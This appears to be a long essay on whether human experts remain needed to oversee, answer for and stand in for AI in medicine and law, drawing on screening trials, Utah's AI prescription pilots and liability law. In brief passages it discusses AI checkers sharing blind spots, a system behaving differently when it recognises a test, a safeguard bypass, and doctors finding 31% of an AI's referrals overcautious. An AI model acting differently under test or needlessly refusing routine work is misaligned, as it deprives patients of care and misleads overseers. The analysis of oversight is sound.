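People could still improve on a chess computer's play after one beat the world champion in 1997, but they lost that advantage over the next two decades. After his defeat by IBM's Deep Blue, the champion, Garry Kasparov, promoted matches in which each player could consult a computer. In 2005 two amateurs using three computers won an online tournament of this kind against teams that included grandmasters. They were unusually good at directing their programs and at deciding which program's suggestions to follow. For some years such teams could beat computers alone, and people cited them as a model for other professions. But chess programs kept improving, and a player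 who overrules a leading one today will usually make the move worse. Chess is also a favourable case for machines, because nobody disputes what counts as winning.

### Breast screening and other recent results

The largest recent success for people and AI working together is in Swedish breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the completed trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI. The AI gave every scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*). The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

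Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for radiologists without it. They had the same rate of false alarms and 44% less reading to do. These percentages count a cancer as missed if it was found between screenings. Sánchez reports 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a difference that could be chance, while screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without it. Most of the improvement in the detection rate therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, some of which might never have harmed anyone. The trial did not measure deaths or unnecessary diagnoses.

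For the oversight argument, the more serious gap is that no group of women had their scans read by AI alone. The trial shows that AI improves on radiologists, but it doesn't show whether adding a radiologist improves on AI alone. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested a different system, made by Google, on 115,973 British mammograms. The system alone found 54.1% of cancers, while the first human reader found 43.7% and raised slightly fewer false alarms. (These figures are lower than the Swedish ones at least partly because the study followed women for 39 months and counted cancers that appeared later.) But when the researchers ran the system at 12 hospital sites, without letting it affect care, they had to reset its alarm threshold because the new scans differed too much from the old ones. So a system that outperforms a radiologist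 on test data can still need people to notice when the data have changed.

Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study in which radiologists showed no measurable improvement when they used a highly capable AI system. They gave its predictions too little weight and counted some evidence twice. If a radiologist and an AI both react to the same shadow, the AI's agreement adds little, but the radiologists treated it as new evidence.

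Scientific peer review gives a better idea of what people might add to an AI that beats them on average. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers, mostly from *Nature Communications*. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from AI. A reviewer based on GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a measure that required a criticism to be correct, significant and well supported, while the best human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2%. About a quarter of the AI systems' criticisms were ones no human had made.

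Yet the AI reviewers also had 16 recurring weaknesses that the human reviewers didn't share, such as weak knowledge of a subfield's methods and losing track of material across several files. When the AAAI, a scientific society for AI, added AI reviews to its 2026 conference, 49.4% of survey respondents agreed that the AI had missed points a human would probably have caught, while only 14.0% disagreed, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026). Newer models have probably lost some of these weaknesses. Still, the human reviewers were useful despite scoring lower overall, because they made different mistakes and an editor could consider both reviews.

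### How a weaker reviewer can still help

A doctor who makes more mistakes than an AI can still help catch the AI's mistakes. Suppose, to use invented figures, that an AI gets 100 of 10,000 diagnoses wrong, and that a doctor who works without seeing its answers gets 500 wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree about roughly 590 cases, and the AI will be wrong in 95 of them. If the hospital always follows the doctor, 500 errors remain, and if it always follows the AI, 100 remain. But if it runs further tests whenever they disagree, and those tests give the correct diagnosis, only about five errors remain, 95% fewer than with the AI alone.

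This result depends on the doctor reaching a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 1999 study in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate after seeing an AI's wrong answer. Teaching people about AI may not be enough, since Sánchez cites a trial in which wrong advice misled physicians trained in AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends asking for an independent judgment first, requiring reasons for agreement as well as disagreement, and auditing a sample of the agreements. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, for example, describes a study in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result, and scans the AI rated as risky went to a joint discussion even if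 neither radiologist had picked them out. This did better than conventional reading.

The supervision threshold, beyond which human review no longer improves the result, is much higher under such a scheme than when the reviewer simply overrules the AI. But checking still becomes less worthwhile as AI improves. If the AI gets only 5 of the 10,000 diagnoses wrong, the doctor will still disagree with it about 500 times, and the hospital will have to investigate more than 100 disagreements for each error it finds. That much work may be justified for a fatal disease but not for a misfiled invoice. And if no test can settle a disagreement, as with many treatment plans, the scheme doesn't work.

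### The missing junior loop

All of this needs people who can form an independent judgment, and the model by Catalini and colleagues describes how an economy might run out of them. In a simplified version of their equation for experience, which counts education as a form of practice, the stock S changes each year by

M + Q − kS

where M is again real work, Q practice in simulations and k the rate at which experience fades. If M and Q stay constant, S settles at (M + Q) / k. With one unit of real work a year, no simulations and an invented k of 5%, that is 20. If AI takes over half the work, S sinks towards 10. This is what the three economists call the missing junior loop. Each firm saves money by giving routine work to AI, and the economy slowly loses the people who could check it.

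The cost of checking a piece of work is

wt / S

where w is the expert's pay and t is the time until results show whether the work was good. Delay counts as a cost because whoever approved the work stays answerable for it until then. Experience lowers the cost by letting the expert foresee results. If a firm will spend at most B on a check, it checks only work whose results arrive within BS / w. Suppose that t is in months and B is half of w. With S at 20, the firm checks work whose results arrive within ten months, and with S at 10, only within five. It will probably still have AI do the slower work because AI is cheap, but nobody will check it.

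Catalini and colleagues note that if pay rises faster than experience, a more experienced expert costs more per check, not less. They attribute the high pay to scarcity, so training more people should reduce it. Simulated practice could also replace some of the lost work, but if a simulation reproduces a task perfectly, AI can learn the task from it too. They conclude that simulations can bring people up to the edge of what a field knows, but not beyond it.

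The last part of the model concerns how far AI does what people want. Call this share A, from 0 to 1. If conditions stay constant, A settles at

A = T / (T + nG)

Here T is the human time spent steering and checking AI, G is the gap between the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply and the share that people can afford to check, and n is how quickly AI drifts from human aims when nobody checks it. With invented values of 0.2 for T, 0.4 for G and 0.5 for n, A is 50%. If firms use AI to check AI, the model multiplies n by I, the penalty for shared blind spots. With I set to 10 and the other values unchanged, A falls to 9%.

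But AI checking also narrows the gap, because firms can afford much more of it. If it halves G, A rises when I is below 2 and falls when I is above 2. The model's pessimistic conclusion about AI checkers therefore depends on the size of I, which Catalini and colleagues assume to be much greater than 1. Drift is also debatable. A finished AI model doesn't change because people stop watching it, so the drift has to come from later versions, for instance through training on unchecked output from earlier ones.

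### How far AI systems share blind spots

There is good evidence that AI models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. If that continues, AI checkers will overlook more of the same mistakes just as people come to rely on them.

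Forecasting shows what this costs. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three leading companies' models on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Among human forecasters it is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. If n forecasters are equally good and their errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging their forecasts is worth as much as having

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

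independent ones. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, and three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1. The pattern in peer review was similar. Pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of their criticisms and pairs of human reviewers in only 3%.

A model is an especially poor judge of its own work. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. The models accepted their own errors more readily than other models' errors.

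None of this shows that the penalty is much greater than 1. In the multiple-choice tests, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about two to three times as often as chance would predict. That is only a rough guide to the penalty, because it leaves out how often two models fail on the same question. People also agree more often than chance would predict, since they fall for the same tempting wrong answers. Most of these studies used old models, but models' errors have been growing more similar, so there is little reason to expect newer models to be more independent.

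Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, provide the best evidence for a smaller penalty. They tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, with each model judging answers from itself, from related models and from unrelated ones. Models gained very little from checking their own answers and most from checks by unrelated models. Stronger models were better at checking unrelated models but worse at checking themselves. The gains were largest in mathematics and logic. So the penalty depends partly on how people design the checking. It is probably severe when a model checks itself and much milder when an unrelated model checks a proof. Nobody has measured the penalty for work whose results take years to appear, where Catalini and colleagues' argument most depends on its being large.

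### Judging the checkers

The best reply to the oversight argument is that much of this is true, but human review will fail anyway once AI has passed the supervision threshold. One person also can't follow what thousands of agents do in a day. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tests whether models can find errors in difficult mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4 could not identify the errors of stronger models. There is little reason to expect less capable people to do better. On this view, only automated or AI-assisted checking can keep up, and its shared blind spots are a reason to build more varied checkers.

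AI can make checking easier for a person. A doctor might never notice that a treatment plan conflicts with a blood test from three years ago, but can confirm the conflict in a minute once an AI points to the test result. Researchers have also proposed having AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. These methods help only where a person can confirm a fault that has been pointed out. They also have to work in practice, which people often take for granted. *READY or Not* (2026), a proposal for testing AI agents before companies use them, treats the success rate of human review as something to measure.

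Somebody still has to decide whether the checkers are good enough. Another AI could assess them, but people would then need a reason to trust that AI. Experts can provide one without being better than the AI at the work. They can plant errors in a thousand cases and count how many the checker finds, or follow cases long enough to learn what happened. Planting realistic errors takes a good understanding of the field, and even then the AI's own errors may be harder to find than the planted ones. A system that recognises a test and behaves differently in it could also pass even if it is unreliable in ordinary use.

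People also have to decide what they want from the AI, however capable it is. When the British researchers reset the level at which Google's system raised an alarm, they also chose how many healthy women to worry for each additional cancer found. A better AI can predict both numbers more accurately, but it can't make the choice on the women's behalf unless somebody has decided that it should. This is a strong argument for keeping people in charge, but a weaker one for giving them ten years of training. Patients already make such choices after a doctor explains the options, and perhaps an AI could explain them as well or better.

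If experts are trained only to oversee AI, a profession needs far fewer of them than it has now. To estimate an error rate of about 1% to within 0.2 percentage points, auditors need a random sample of roughly 9,500 cases, and the sample size is almost the same whether the AI handles one million cases a year or a hundred million. If each auditor can review 2,000 cases a year, five are enough. A country would need separate audits for each specialty and type of hospital, and rare disasters require much larger samples, but the total might still be hundreds of doctors rather than tens of thousands.

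A profession can't train only those few hundred, though, because nobody knows at the start which students will become good enough. If one trainee in ten becomes good enough, a country that wants 300 auditors has to train 3,000 people. All of them will need real cases to practise on, including some they work through before seeing the AI's answer.

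## Whether an accountable human must also be competent

One argument for training human experts rests on accountability, the duty to explain a decision and bear its consequences. When a treatment goes wrong, somebody owes the patient an explanation, and on this view nobody can fairly answer for a decision they were unable to judge. The argument could therefore hold even after human review has stopped improving results. If it is right, every serious decision needs an expert who can judge it and answer for it, however good AI becomes. That would keep many more doctors in work than auditing AI, which might employ a few hundred.

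### Four meanings of "responsible"

Calling someone responsible for an outcome may mean that they caused it, have to explain it, deserve blame for it, or have to pay for it. When a doctor works alone, all four usually apply to the doctor, so there is little need to separate them.

Suppose an AI drafts a treatment plan for a man with an irregular heartbeat. The plan includes the usual dose of an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents clots but can cause bleeding. A blood test from the week before shows that his kidneys are failing, so the drug will build up in his body. A hospital doctor spends three minutes on the plan and signs it. Ten days later the man has a serious bleed.

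The AI's draft and the doctor's signature both caused the bleed, since the patient would not have taken that dose without both. Something can cause harm without understanding anything, as ice on a road can. The doctor also has to explain to the family what happened. She can explain how failing kidneys affect the drug, but probably not why the AI didn't account for the blood test.

If the test result was on her screen and she didn't look at it, much of the blame is hers. If the software never imported the result and the hospital allowed her three minutes for each plan, more of the blame belongs to the managers who bought the system and set her workload. If the AI took the result into account and chose a dose that most specialists would have accepted, perhaps nobody is to blame.

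Payment is also a separate matter. An American hospital generally pays for the negligence of doctors it employs, even if its managers did nothing wrong. New Zealand has a public fund that compensates patients for injuries from treatment without requiring proof of fault. A separate commissioner investigates complaints about care, so patients can get an explanation without suing.

### Why blame seems to require expertise

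We usually blame people only if they could have known better and acted differently. So we would not usually blame a signatory who could not have recognised the wrong dose, even if she signed freely. A hospital must therefore either give her the expertise to judge the plan, if it wants to hold her to account, or stop treating her signature as a judgment.

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn would leave nobody to hold to account. He started from the ordinary rule that people answer for a machine only if they can know how it will behave and can control it. The maker of a lift knows what it will do in normal use, so the maker answers for design faults and the operator for misuse. But a learning machine follows rules that its maker never wrote and its operator can't read. Matthias concluded that neither can fairly be held responsible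 for what it does, so society must either give up such machines or accept harms for which nobody is justly responsible.

There is a gap in blame, but it is narrower than he suggests. A hospital can learn roughly how often an AI makes errors, as it does with a drug's side effects, even though it can't predict each one. If it tested the system properly and told patients the risk, a rare bad outcome may be nobody's fault, which is already common in medicine. If it skipped the tests, somebody is to blame. A cardiologist can't predict the AI's next error either, so she narrows the gap only if she reviews the plan well enough to catch some errors before they reach the patient.

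The anthropologist Madeleine Elish described the opposite danger, that people will blame somebody anyway. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that just as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside, the human nearest to an automated system can protect the system and its makers by absorbing the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Investigators at first put much of the blame on the operators, but a light on their control panel had suggested that a valve was closed when it was stuck open.

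The death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona in 2018 is a harder case. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, and the woman in the driver's seat later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had been looking at her phone, so she deserved some of the blame. But Uber had given her the dull job of watching a car that nearly always drove itself, and had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking. Better driving skills would hardly have helped her. The doctor with three minutes per plan is in a similar position, however good her training. Expertise therefore makes blame fair only if the person blamed also has the time, information and authority to use it.

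### People who answer for what they do not understand

Strict product liability is the clearest counterexample to the claim that responsibility requires expertise. In much of the United States, a shop that sells a defective ladder may have to compensate a customer who falls, even if the shop could not have found the defect. The usual justification is that businesses can spread the cost over all their customers and will demand safer products from their suppliers. The European Union's revised product liability directive extends this kind of liability to software placed on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person still has to show that the product was defective, which normally requires expert evidence.

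Ministers also answer for work they could not do. A British health minister needs no medical training but has to explain the health service's failures to Parliament. In 1954 the agriculture minister, Thomas Dugdale, resigned over his department's handling of farmland at Crichel Down, although his officials had made most of the mistakes. This works because a minister can order people who understand the work to find out what happened, and can then change the policy or the staff. If AI did all of a department's work and nobody else understood it, the minister would have to rely on the AI's account of its own mistakes.

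A person can bear the consequences of a decision, or take public responsibility for it, without being able to judge it. Explaining the decision properly still requires someone who understands the subject, but that doesn't have to be the person who signed it.

### What the law requires now

American lawyers have to be competent whether or not they use AI. Rule 1.1 of the American Bar Association's model rules, which most states have adopted in some form, requires "the legal knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation reasonably necessary for the representation". The association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies this to generative AI. Lawyers need a "reasonable understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the tool they use, but they don't have to become experts. How much they have to check depends on the tool and the task, and they may not rely on AI alone for work that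 calls for professional judgment. Senior lawyers must also set policies for using AI and supervise the people who use it.

Courts have enforced these duties mostly against lawyers who cited cases that AI had invented. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), a federal judge in Wyoming fined a lawyer $3,000 and removed him from the case over a motion that cited eight such cases. The judge also fined two of his colleagues $1,000 each because their names were on the motion and they had not checked it. Later that year, in *Johnson v. Dunn*, a judge in Alabama decided that fines were not working as a deterrent and disqualified three lawyers from the case. These rulings confirm that lawyers who sign a filing are still promising that they have checked it. But anyone can look up whether a case exists, so the lawyers were punished for carelessness, and the rulings reveal little about how much expertise the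 law requires.

Martin, in *The AI Law Professor*, expects firms to ask juniors to check AI's work without teaching them how. He wants new lawyers to have an apprenticeship in "verification and judgment", in which they set rules for AI, document its use and judge whether a draft serves the client. That would help them meet the duty to supervise, though he offers no evidence that it would produce the same judgment as the older kind of training.

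States forbid people to practise medicine without a licence, which normally takes years of supervised work to get. In malpractice cases, courts compare a doctor's care with what a reasonably competent doctor in the same field would have done. The Federation of State Medical Boards advised in 2024 that physicians who choose to use AI accept responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations. In the anticoagulant case, the doctor could not defend herself merely by saying that the AI had suggested the dose.

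The EU's AI Act is unusual in requiring the people who oversee high-risk AI to be competent. Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that these people can "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations of the high-risk AI system", interpret its output, resist relying on it automatically, override it and stop it. For certain systems that identify people from biometric data, at least two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

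Neither article requires overseers to be able to do the work themselves. A nurse who knew a triage system's weaknesses well might qualify without being able to replace a senior emergency doctor. Many professional uses of AI, such as drafting contracts in a law firm, fall outside the high-risk category. The duties do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, including emergency triage, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

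### Changing the law

All these rules date from a time when a human had to do or check the work, and legislators can change them. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which is not yet fully in force, protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for how the car drives itself and makes an authorised company responsible instead. Some medical software, such as the eye-screening system IDx-DR, already works without a doctor's review.

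Utah has gone further with prescriptions. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend a state rule for one company for up to a year, with possible extensions. In October 2025 it signed a contract with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for 192 drugs, including treatments for diabetes and depression. The patient proves her identity and photographs the old label. The AI then checks her prescription records, asks about side effects and other medicines, and either approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It can't prescribe a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

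Utah's contract, the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), has three phases. In the first, doctors review 250 patients' renewals before the renewals go to the pharmacy. In the second, they review the next 1,000 patients' renewals after they have gone. In the third, they check only 5% to 10% of renewals each month. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state has since made the first phase stricter, and each group of drugs now needs 250 prescriptions of its own before it can move to the second.

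A doctor's name will still be on every prescription in the later phases. But under the contract, the state's licensing agency will not discipline a doctor who relies on the AI "solely by being the named prescriber" and has no contact with the patient. In its answers to the public, the office describes the named doctor as an accountable practitioner behind every order and says that licensing standards for such doctors are unchanged. That is hard to reconcile with the contract, which lets a doctor be the named prescriber for decisions she has never seen.

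Patients keep the right to sue. David Nau, a pharmacy professor quoted in Drug Topics' *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (2026), says Doctronic has acknowledged that it and its physicians are liable for problems the AI causes. The doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for it, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told the programme that courts have not settled whether the company behind the AI is also responsible, mostly because nobody has brought them the question. So a doctor might have to answer in court for a renewal that no human had read. This resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, although the doctor has agreed to the role and somebody else may pay the damages.

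### What happened in Utah

The service went live in January 2026, and the state published five months of results. Per 1,000 requests, the AI recommended about 720 renewals and referred the other 280 to a doctor. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals (about 655). For the other 65, they wanted more information, such as a lab result. They considered 31% of the AI's referrals (about 87) too cautious.

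Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* adds that a first or second doctor found 97% of the recommended renewals appropriate. This figure is biased in the AI's favor, because a second doctor reviewed only the cases in which the first had withheld approval. Second doctors might also have objected to some of the approved cases if they had reviewed them. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has commissioned an independent review. The state's slides for its medical board, State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, report that doctors agreed with the AI about as often as with each other. That is encouraging, but it does not measure whether patients did better or worse.

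After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a hostile user could exploit, and there was no strong evidence of benefit yet. More importantly, the pilot was still in its first phase in August, so a doctor had approved every prescription renewal in these results. The results show how often doctors agree with the AI, but not what happens when it acts alone.

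The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state in April, complaining that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. It asked the state to suspend the pilot, arguing that a renewal requires a fresh clinical decision about doses, side effects and whether the drug still works. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) refused because a licensed physician was still reviewing every refill. This was a fair defence of the first phase, but the pilot is meant to test whether the state can remove that review. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of an article in JAMA Health Forum, says that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for check-ups, and that automatic renewal may end those visits.

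Utah has since also let AI start treatment. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot by Nolla Health in which AI prescribes creams and gels for acne. A physician approves the prescriptions for the first 100 patients. The AI then prescribes for 500 more by itself, and doctors review those prescriptions afterwards. The AI can choose only from pre-approved treatments and can't treat severe acne. This is a much easier job than a senior dermatologist's, so even complete success would be weak evidence for letting AI handle hard cases alone.

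A state can't waive federal law, either. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needed FDA review, and whether federal law lets anyone but a licensed human prescribe. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal law technically don't let AI handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene in Utah.

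The state's slides list several permanent arrangements it might adopt, including licensing AI much as states license doctors, with federal evaluation, a "digital residency" under state monitoring, and continuing enforcement. A licence could limit what an AI may do, and the state could withdraw it. But an AI that loses its licence does not suffer the way a disgraced doctor does, so the threat of withdrawal would have to deter the company that owns it.

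### Moving the liability to developers and insurers

In March 2026 Doctronic's terms of service still disclaimed liability for its system. Public Citizen (2026), an American consumer group, complained that clinicians stay liable while AI health companies try to avoid the same accountability, and supported the medical board's call for a suspension. Utah now forbids companies in its pilots from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm. They must also carry insurance that explicitly covers AI's errors, or set aside funds to pay for them. In a separate pilot for psychiatric drugs, the Utah Department of Commerce likewise waives some licensing enforcement but no liability.

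Catalini and colleagues expect such arrangements to become a business, which they call "Liability-as-a-Service". A company would sell a guaranteed result instead of software and pay if the result was bad. They argue that as AI makes expert work cheap, more of the profit will go to firms that can price and absorb the risk of rare disasters. They also want governments to make companies bear the cost of such disasters, because careless firms could otherwise undercut careful ones.

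Placing liability on developers makes sense, since they can correct an error for every patient at once. But insurers first need to know how often the AI fails. Suppose a harmful renewal costs $100,000 in compensation. After 250 renewals without harm, an insurer can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1.2% of renewals cause harm, so the expected cost could be as high as $1,200 per renewal. After 1,250, that upper limit falls to $240. The insurer would need around 75,000 renewals without harm to bring it down to $4, about a tenth of the $39 Doctronic charges for a video visit with a doctor.

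Real premiums would start lower, because insurers know that ordinary renewals rarely cause harm. To apply that knowledge to the AI, they need someone who can judge whether it fails on the same patients and in the same ways as doctors do. Insurance therefore replaces the doctors who sign each prescription with far fewer experts who assess the system.

Insurance also does not fulfill the other kinds of responsibility. If an insurer pays the man with the bleed, his family may still want to know why he received the wrong dose and whether it will happen to someone else. A settlement can make these answers harder to get, because companies often pay on condition that nobody discusses the case.

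### A duty to use AI

Once AI is safer than professionals, a doctor who refuses to use it could be negligent. In a well-known American precedent, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Medical malpractice law defers more to doctors' customary practice, so a duty to use AI would probably take longer to reach hospitals. Formal Opinion 512 already acknowledges that lawyers may one day need AI to do certain tasks competently.

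A doctor with a duty to consult AI could still make up her own mind, but doing so could be legally risky. Suppose, as in the last section's example, that she and the AI disagree about 590 of 10,000 diagnoses and the AI is right in 495 of them. If she overrules it whenever they disagree, she will be wrong at least five times in six, and each time the patient's lawyer can point to the correct answer she rejected. She would be safer always deferring to the AI, even in the cases where she is right. The law would then penalize her for using her own judgment, even though it still required her signature as a sign that she had used it.

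In *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau feared that malpractice law would push hospitals to rely entirely on AI, and that human diagnostic skill would then decline. They proposed changing the standard of care to require meaningful human participation. That is sensible while human review catches errors, but once it no longer does, a patient could reasonably object to receiving worse care to preserve doctors' skills.

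### How many experts accountability requires

Accountability requires the most experts if a competent human must review every serious decision before it takes effect. If a proper review takes a third as long as making the decision, a profession would need about a third as many people for this work as it does without AI. Once review no longer improves results, the fairness argument doesn't justify such a demanding requirement. It is a good reason not to blame people who could not have known better, but it doesn't show that someone must always be to blame.

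The case for having a human expert explain the AI's decisions is stronger. American hospitals admit roughly 34 million patients a year. Giving each of them half an hour with an expert who could do this would take 17 million hours, or about 8,500 doctors working 2,000 hours a year, which is under 1% of the country's doctors. Many patients would probably not use the half hour, because AI may explain most decisions better than a tired doctor would.

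The smallest group would investigate only when something had gone wrong. Suppose a country receives 10,000 serious complaints a year and each takes 40 hours of expert time. About 200 full-time experts could handle them, though in practice the country would need more to cover every specialty and region. Patients have a strong claim to at least this level of investigation. A hospital or court can't simply trust the AI's explanation when the AI or its developer may be at fault, and another AI may have the same flaw.

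These investigators have to tell an avoidable error from bad luck, which takes experience of treating patients, and to reconstruct what information the system had and what it did at the time. They must be independent of the company that built the system, and someone with the power to withdraw it has to act on their findings. That person can be a minister or a hospital director with no medical training, but the investigators will need years of clinical practice before they can do the job. A doctor who only signs prescriptions needs a licence and an insurer, but she couldn't answer a patient's questions.

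## Keeping human competence for when AI fails

A few hundred auditors and investigators could check an AI and explain its mistakes, but they could not do its work if it stopped. If a country leaves its scans and treatment plans to AI, its patients will still need care when the AI fails. A country can prepare for this by keeping a human reserve, a group of people who stay able to do the work without AI, mainly so that they can take over or check when AI fails. The argument for a reserve holds even if AI is far better than every human expert, because the alternative during a failure may be no treatment at all. How many people the reserve should have depends on the kind of failure and how long it lasts.

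### What can fail, and for how long

Most outages last minutes or hours. *Schooled by AI* (Yousry, 2026) describes American medical residents on a mission trip to Uganda who lost power while relying on an AI tool. A second AI would help then only if it had its own power supply and didn't need the same network. A human can take over at once if they are already in the room and their skills are current, but a retired specialist an hour's drive away can do little for a bleeding patient.

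Loss of access can last much longer. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government seemed worried about a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards, though the company considered the problem minor. Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). According to Lawfare, this was the first time the United States had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. The people barred included cyber defenders in partner countries (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). The government allowed a limited return of Mythos on June 26 and lifted the controls on June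 30. Both models were back on July 1, after 19 days.

Nobody needed human experts in reserve to get through those 19 days. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's less powerful models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working, and other companies' models were unaffected. A second AI would have done most of the work, though somewhat less well. This suggests that a hospital should have a second supplier, or a copy of an open model on its own computers, where no foreign government can switch it off. But a wider order could cover every American model, and a hospital can't easily tell which ones are at risk. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that in October the administration had still not published its framework for AI models.

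An attack can do more damage because it may reach the records and networks that every AI depends on. In May 2021 criminals encrypted computers belonging to Ireland's public health service, which then shut down all its IT systems. Staff went back to paper and hospitals cancelled many appointments. The attackers handed over a decryption key within a week, but the service needed about four months to restore nearly everything. A second AI would have helped little without the patients' records. Doctors and nurses could keep working, though slowly, because they could examine patients and decide what to do without a computer.

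AI can also keep running in a situation unlike anything in its training. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a program that warned of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, because covid had changed the mix of patients and the program was raising false alarms. Such a failure lasts until somebody collects new data, which can take months, and a second AI trained on similar data would probably go wrong too. It is less clear how much human experts would help. Doctors didn't know how to treat covid at first either, and it was June 2020 before a British trial showed that a steroid cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. The Michigan program was also much simpler than current AI, which can reason about a disease that wasn't in its training data. Human experts may still be quicker to notice that something is new, since they see the patients, but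 they wouldn't necessarily know what to do about it.

The best argument for keeping human experts in reserve is common-cause failure, in which several systems fail at once because they share a flaw, a supplier or a dependency. On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Researchers later found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals they examined. Most of the affected services came back within hours, but people had to repair many computers by hand.

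A backup AI system helps much less when it can fail from the same cause as the first. Suppose each of two systems is down 1% of the time, or 88 hours a year. If their failures are unrelated, both are down together for only about 53 minutes a year. If a tenth of each system's downtime comes from a cause that affects both, that rises to about nine and a half hours. A third system with the same weakness would cut this by less than an hour. AI models also share blind spots, so two working systems may still make the same mistake. A country should therefore buy a second, different AI before it pays for a human reserve, and make the reserve large enough to cover the failures that would stop both.

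### Whether competence fades without use

Human experts kept in reserve for when AI fails are no use if they have forgotten how to work without it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes deskilling, which is losing an ability, from never-skilling, which is failing to develop it because AI did the work. Today's senior experts risk deskilling, and beginners risk never-skilling.

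The most discussed evidence of deskilling is a Polish study of colonoscopy, a bowel examination in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) followed 19 doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 their four centres introduced an AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months or so before the introduction, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The fall remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

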